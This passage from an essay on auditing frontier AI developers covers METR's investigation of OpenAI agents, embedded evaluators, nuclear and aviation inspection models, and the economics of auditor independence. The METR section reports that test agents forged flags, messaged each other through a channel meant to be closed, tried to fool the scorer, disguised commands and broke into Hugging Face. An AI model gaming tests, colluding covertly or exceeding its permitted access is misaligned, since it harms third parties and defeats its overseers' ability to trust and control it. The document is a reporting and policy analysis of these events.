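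Another non-profit, Epoch AI, did accept money from a developer, OpenAI, to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on it, far above earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after that announcement, and later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had to rely on its word. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It now depends heavily on one donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the foundation has given it more than $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

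### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In early 2026 METR tried working with several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR says they had no editorial control.

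In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that in the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

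About 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR checked, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands.

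Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the non-profit Redwood Research, did the work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them more transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable".

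METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response to the attack. Readers can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI investigated properly or fixed the problem.

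OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR kept the right to say whether the redactions had removed anything important, and said they had not, except in cases it identifies in the report.

In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relationships with companies and that it worried its report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. IESBA would probably call this a self-interest threat, even though no fee was involved. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

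A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes and can legally demand evidence. METR has asked for something milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

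### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

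OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

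Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any improper contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

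Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true. OpenAI might have objected to particular information he shared but not to METR's investigation. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he shared and what the rules allowed. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

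### Why developers called for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models. He proposed that each developer host embedded evaluators, such as METR, with an employee's level of access, so that companies would know whether their rivals were slowing down too. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei says the evaluators would report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

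*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. The AI Evaluator Forum also cites calls by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella for embedded evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. A company may use the model internally for months before then, and the model could do harm during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which a test of the model alone would not cover. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so a test just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

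### The Forum's conditions and the first agreements

Signatories of the Forum's letter include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some run evaluation organisations that might get this work, though others have nothing obvious to gain. The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which began in October.

| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
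| The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control | METR takes no money from Anthropic but uses free tokens; Anthropic can require redactions |
| The developer embeds several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
| The evaluator can publish its methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the board | METR publishes its results and can disclose that Anthropic made redactions |
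| The developer cannot retaliate, and the evaluator's funding is safe if it is critical | METR's income comes from others, but Anthropic controls its access |
| The evaluator has the same access as highly privileged employees | METR's access is "employee-like" |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But the right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. For example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), although METR could still state its main conclusions.

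The Forum would allow only temporary redactions that protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also wants evaluators to speak candidly with a developer's staff one to one. In its condition on retaliation, the Forum protects evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them. That looks like a gap after the dismissals at OpenAI. A developer could fill it by stating in writing what its staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish them for sharing it.

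OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not give assessors the same access as an employee. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which requires less than Altman's pledge. The agreements cover a first phase, so access could still widen.

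### Can embedded evaluators hold a developer to account?

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges argues that METR cannot provide such oversight because it has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The last point undermines Amodei's comparison with banks, because bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their findings.

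Embedded evaluators also face the familiarity threat in IESBA's code. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that these evaluators get a desk and a badge, and enjoy going for drinks with the staff on Fridays. Rotating them would help, but a new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). Developers don't usually make safety claims precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can work out standards together. The redactions at Anthropic and OpenAI make this harder.

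Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial solution, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For instance, if a developer claimed that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, an evaluator with an employee's access could look for uses it misses. This would be an audit in ISO's sense, because the criterion would exist before the work began. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was closer to an accident investigation. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

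### Donors, access and a small pool of staff

A non-profit that charges no fees, such as METR, has no paying clients to lose, unlike O'Neil's firm. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could still test released models as an ordinary customer, and some donors might give it more for having been strict. But it would lose the access that makes its work valuable, and its footnote on the OpenAI report shows that this kind of dependence can influence an unpaid auditor.

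Donors probably have more influence over what a non-profit studies than over what it finds. METR's mission is to prevent catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its assessments of developers concentrate on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Those assessments would be little help to a hospital that wants to know whether a model misdiagnoses women more often than men, so someone else would have to fund that audit. Donors who care about one danger may also prefer findings that it is serious, which gives the non-profit a reason to exaggerate. Publishing the data would let other researchers check for exaggeration.

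The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. METR lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six inside one developer is a large commitment. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, as Barnes did at OpenAI before she founded METR. They also move between evaluators. Greenblatt worked on the August investigation as a contractor from Redwood Research and is now on METR's staff list. If a few organisations share staff and methods, a second opinion from one of them is less useful than it seems.

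METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Excluding everyone with a friend at a frontier developer might leave too few people who could do the work. It would be more practical to keep people off assessments of companies where they have close personal ties, and to have a team from another background, such as university researchers, repeat part of each assessment.

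Even a well-staffed non-profit has no power to stop a release. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that such evaluations achieve little until the law forbids dangerous models, and that no outside evaluation, as far as the author knew, had ever blocked or delayed a model's release. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could warn the developer and publish whatever was not redacted, but the developer could still release the model.

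## International organisations as auditors

An auditor run jointly by many governments could have legal powers that METR lacks. Its founders would have to decide whether it inspects AI developers directly, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, or inspects the national regulators that supervise those developers, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety.

### Nuclear inspections

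The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, which it calls "safeguards" work. Member countries fund it, mostly through compulsory contributions that depend on the size of their economies, so the operator of a nuclear plant neither chooses nor pays the inspectors. But a government can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

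A country can join the IAEA without accepting safeguards (IAEA, 2021). It accepts them by signing a separate agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires of all its members except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. These five, which had nuclear weapons before the treaty, give the IAEA a list of facilities they are willing to open, and it chooses which to inspect. A similar exemption would ruin an AI treaty, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

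Under a full agreement, a country declares what nuclear material it has and where. According to the IAEA, inspectors compare a plant's records with the country's reports, check the material itself, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. Routine inspections cover only agreed points within a plant. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. Countries must also agree to the protocol, and the IAEA's *Legally bound* reports that only 135 of the 181 countries with full agreements have done so.

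The IAEA cannot force a country to admit inspectors or fine it for refusing. If a country refuses an inspection, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council. In 1993 North Korea refused to open two suspect sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Council, which urged the country to reconsider. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States and China can each veto such sanctions, so the Council would be unlikely to punish either of them for shielding an AI developer from inspection.

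Mökander and colleagues cite the IAEA's voluntary audits of nuclear medicine as their precedent, not its safeguards. A hospital department first audits itself, and then visiting specialists check, for example, how staff prepare radioactive drugs and protect patients. The specialists recommend improvements, but the IAEA does not punish a hospital that ignores them. An AI auditor that worked this way could help a willing developer but would probably miss anything the developer wanted to hide.

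Nuclear safeguards would also be hard to adapt to AI. Inspectors can notice that some uranium is missing, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that developers use for training. That would show who can train a large model, but not whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. They would have to test the model to find that out, and perhaps learn how the developer built it.

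### Audits of aviation authorities

ICAO, a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, sets aviation safety standards. Since 1999 it has audited the national authorities that enforce them, but it does not audit airlines. It borrows many of its auditors from national authorities, much as INPO borrows inspectors from nuclear companies.

The auditors work through up to 790 questions, such as whether an authority has enough qualified inspectors. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. The table shows how the average scores of 159 countries changed in four of the eight categories, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

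| What the auditors check | Average in 2014 | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The country has adequate aviation laws | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| The authority's technical staff are qualified | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| The authority keeps checking airlines and others it has licensed | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| The authority makes sure that known safety problems are solved | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries improved most at training their staff and least at getting known problems fixed. A country can copy another's aviation law, but enforcing it takes money and a willingness to upset airlines. An international auditor of AI regulators would probably find the same gap between law and enforcement.

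The overall average rose only about six points in ten years, from 62.5 to 68.7 percent, but individual countries can improve much faster. Nigeria scored 70 percent in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). It then corrected many of the faults, and a follow-up visit in April 2026 raised its score to 91 percent, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 countries had improved, by 21 points on average, and 39 had got worse, by 15 points.

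ICAO has audited 187 countries, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic. It depends on their cooperation, and some put off its visits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and other checks in 2025, and seven postponements. But a country that ignores a formal request for information can receive a negative finding for that alone.

### How other countries enforce the standards

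If ICAO finds that a country is letting an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards, and that this creates an immediate risk, it warns all its members. It cannot ground an airline itself, so each member decides what to do.

The United States makes its own checks on foreign aviation authorities. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team spends about a week with an authority and compares its work with ICAO's standards. If the authority falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones.

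The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add American routes, and American airlines could not sell tickets under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights. The FAA sent experts to help Mexico and restored its rating after more than two years, according to AviTrader's *FAA reinstates Mexico’s category 1 aviation safety rating*.

The FAA (2022) says that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, but 90 percent of the countries it now rates meet ICAO's standards. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the FAA drops countries from its list if their airlines have stopped serving the United States and their authorities have lost contact with the FAA. An audit of a regulator can also miss bad judgement. For example, the FAA, which holds other countries to ICAO's standards, approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

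### Certifying countries instead of developers

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforce them. Under one version of the standards, each country would license large data centres, the companies that train large models, and the models themselves. The licences would cover models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois act. Small countries without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

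Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. International sanctions are often weak because each country hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that any country failing to impose them could lose its own certificate.

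Their plan also answers the objection that international inspectors could pass a developer's secrets to a rival country. American officials would examine American developers, and the international auditors would check the officials' work. The auditors could ask whether the officials had tested each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, whether the testers were qualified, and what happened when a model failed. They would not need to know how the developer had trained the model.

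This only partly protects secrets. Suppose an American developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The organisation's licensing threshold would then be too high, but the United States might not want to explain why. It could recommend a lower threshold without giving a reason, but other countries might not agree. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's precautions for intelligence reports, which only a few staff may see, but they expect countries would still withhold some information.

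The arrangement also depends on trusting the national regulator, which may want its country's developers to succeed. Two of the people who wrote the proposal worked at Microsoft, and a large American company might well prefer its own government to foreign inspectors. The argument about secrets could still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask how the international auditors would detect a lenient regulator. They could repeat a sample of its tests, for example, but they would then need some access to the models.

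The trade bans may be the weakest part of the plan. The United States had power over Mexico because Mexican airlines need American passengers. Few countries could threaten to do without both American and Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could follow. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the bans, because they couldn't tell from looking at a shoe whether a company had used an uncertified model to design it.

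The United States would probably fail a strict version of this audit today, because its federal testing centre has no legal power over developers. The EU would have a better chance, because its Commission has that power.

### Joint tests by national institutes

No international organisation audits frontier developers or certifies their regulators. The closest equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was founded in 2024 and consists of government AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

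The institutes ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third set in July 2025. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

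In the part that Singapore led, the institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Even in its best language, one model behaved safely only about 57 percent of the time, and the other about 35 percent. In an earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best results were around 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may still behave unsafely when it carries out tasks.

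The institutes also used two other models to grade the results. The models disagreed with human graders in 23 and 28 percent of cases and were more lenient in most languages. An auditor who relied on such a model could approve an agent that a human grader would have failed.

In the part that Britain led, three institutes tested two models on hacking tasks. Software faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the results may have understated their abilities. One model also did worse when the testers raised a setting that makes its answers more random, while the other's results hardly changed. Two national auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model just because they set up their tests differently.

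These exercises were research into testing methods rather than audits. The institutes did not name the models or judge whether any developer had met a requirement, so a hospital could not use the results to choose a product. The research is still relevant to auditing because auditors in different countries need comparable methods before they can rely on one another's findings. In 2026 the network completed its first guide for third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records.

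### What the United States and China have agreed

An international inspector would be of limited use unless both the United States and China took part. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he called for AI to remain under human control, while President Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). Even so, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

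On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States and China agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

The two governments have announced nothing that gives either of them, or an international body, the right to inspect AI developers. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But Chinese officials would have to take their word for it unless investigators trusted by both sides could examine the agents' records.

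### Legitimacy and speed

An international auditor's main advantage is that its findings might persuade people who distrust the developer's government. Chinese officials have little reason to accept the American and British finding that Kimi K3 was less capable than American models at cyberattacks. They might accept it from a team that included Chinese specialists and used methods China had helped choose.

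An international auditor's legitimacy depends on who governs it. Countries with advanced AI industries may refuse to join unless they have extra influence, and other countries may distrust an auditor that gives them that influence. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI organisation could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI and also for countries that mainly buy AI from abroad.

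A group of allies could start sooner and share secrets more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its findings. The network of institutes is already partly such a group. Its American member, then called CAISI, said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Because all members presumably have national interests to defend, there is good reason to let several institutes repeat an important test.

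Even an international auditor that every country accepted would be slow. Countries needed years to agree on the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq, whereas developers release major AI models every few months. An international body is therefore better suited to auditing regulators, whose powers and staff change slowly, than to testing every new model. Auditing regulators would give buyers less information about particular products, however. ICAO warns travellers not to assume that an airline is unsafe because ICAO has found fault with its country's oversight. Similarly, a hospital should not assume that a model is safe because the developer's home country has a certificate.

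## Who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Private firms will probably do a large share of the auditing, no matter how much testing public bodies do, because developers are expected to hire private firms under both the Illinois act and the White House accord. Whether a hired firm reports what it finds depends partly on what it would lose by doing so.

### When a false clean report pays

Suppose an audit firm finds that a developer released a model without the risk review that the developer's own policy requires. The firm can report this or issue a clean report.

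Let F be the profit the firm expects from keeping the client, and let q be the amount by which an adverse report raises the chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the firm qF on average. A false clean report costs nothing unless someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is p, and exposure would cost the firm L in damages, fines and lost business, the false report costs pL on average. A firm that cares only about money will therefore report the fault if

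pL > qF

For example, suppose that F is $10 million, q is 0.5 and L is $40 million. An honest report costs the firm $5 million on average, so a false report is the worse choice only if p is above 12.5 percent. A firm that sees a 10 percent chance of exposure would lose less by lying. If the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, q is zero and any chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice.

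q is zero only if the developer also has no say in whether the firm gets the next contract. An auditor with a guaranteed three-year term still has a reason to please the developer in the third year if the developer decides on renewal. Who pays the auditor matters less than who can replace it. q can be zero even when the developer pays, as long as only a regulator can replace the auditor, and it is still positive when a charity pays but the developer can replace the auditor.

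Exposure often comes years later, which makes lying more attractive. If the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $40 million loss in five years is worth about $25 million today, so p would have to exceed 20 percent to deter lying. The Illinois act does little to raise L because it sets no penalty for an auditor's careless work.

### Large firms and their reputations

The risk of losing its other clients can deter an audit firm from helping one client cheat. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued on this basis that large firms do better audits. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her reasoning. Auditors spend the first year learning a client's business, so later audits cost them less. Firms therefore bid below cost to win a client and make their profit in later years. A client has some power over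 the firm because it can take away that profit by leaving early. But if people discover that the firm helped one client cheat, it may lose the profit from all the others too.

Suppose each client is worth $10 million to the firm and a scandal over one client's audit would drive all the others away. A firm with 20 clients would lose $190 million, so a 2.7 percent chance of exposure would be enough to keep it honest. A firm with three clients would lose only $20 million, so the chance would have to exceed 25 percent. A firm that audits only frontier developers would probably have only a handful of clients, so it would have little other business to lose.

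The evidence on firm size is mixed. Lennox, in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, found that large firms warned of financial distress more accurately in their reports, after he allowed for differences between their clients. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the research on size inconclusive and add that a partner's career can depend heavily on individual clients even if the firm's survival does not. Simunic and Stein also doubt that a larger bond makes an auditor more likely to discover a fault.

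DeAngelo's argument also depends on the auditor's other clients objecting to leniency. A hospital would avoid an auditor that had covered up a fault, but the developer chooses the auditor, and a developer with something to hide might prefer that auditor because of the cover-up.

### Bribes and random checks

A developer can also offer the auditor something extra for a clean report. If the offer is worth B to the auditor, honest reporting is more profitable only if pL > qF + B. In the example above, consulting work that brought the auditor $20 million in profit would raise the required chance of exposure from 12.5 to 62.5 percent. A developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delayed release could easily afford to offer such work.

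In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarree analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, shareholders use auditors to check on a manager who knows more than the shareholders do and can bribe the auditor. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to pay, so the harshest possible punishment is not the best policy. If a legislature raised fines on developers but did nothing about their auditors, it could make collusion more tempting.

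Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They show that it can be best to use the external auditor at random. A hired AI audit firm is more like their internal auditor, because it can gain from pleasing the developer. The closest match to their solution would be a hired firm that audits every year and a government institute that sometimes repeats the work. They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. Both conditions may fail if a developer restricts the auditor's access and faces a $1 million fine.

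### Bias without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors who favour a client probably believe they are being fair, rather than knowingly lying. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to accept evidence for it easily and look for flaws in evidence against it. Threatening to punish liars does little to prevent this bias, because these auditors do not think they are lying.

They describe how the problem can grow. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean the auditor admitting the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, both may be hiding what they did. An AI auditor who accepted a weak test of one model could find it awkward to reject the same test for the next model.

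Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether professional auditors favour whoever hires them. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five invented accounting cases with no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent, although neither had a real client to lose.

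The difference is modest and comes from one small study. The first group also valued the companies' accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. But these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and the consent form they signed had "independence and bias" in its title. Real clients might influence auditors more.

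In another experiment, members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. The agents earned a $3 bonus if their private estimate of the company's value was close to impartial experts' estimate. Even so, their estimates were biased towards the side they represented. Three dollars is a small incentive, but the agents also had little reason to favour a stranger they had just met.

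This research seems to weaken the case for two common remedies. One is to have auditors form their own view before they see the client's. Moore and colleagues recommended something similar in 2006, but in the 2010 experiment with auditors, the order made no detectable difference. The other is to disclose the conflict of interest, as Desai and many others propose for AI. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to give biased advice, and that people who know about the conflict still struggle to discount the advice enough.

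### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors get their work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator.

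The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the scheme already had safeguards that seemed strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, or $480, while proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of them.

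The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
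4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had reported that 93 percent met the limit for particles in smoke, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

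The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported smoke particle levels just below the limit at 39 percent of plants, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

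Random assignment brought q close to zero, and the repeat readings raised p. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. They argue that some of the changes would fail alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, for instance, plants could keep choosing lenient auditors.

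Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom took severe action against plants slightly above a limit, but it usually threatened to close those more than ten times above it or cut off their power or water. Honest audits apparently changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It fell by almost half when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

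They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

Two differences make it hard to predict how well the same reform would work for AI. First, another team can measure the pollution in waste water fairly accurately, repeat a benchmark on the same version of a model, or check the date of a risk review, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are good enough. Second, the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up many of their figures, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate lying than about unconscious bias.

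### Who pays for credit ratings

Frontier AI auditing may come to look more like the market for credit ratings, in which a few large agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for ratings, but the agencies later began to charge the companies that issue bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In 2012 the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

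Duflo and colleagues cite two more recent studies with similar results. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charges issuers had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made from bundles of debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

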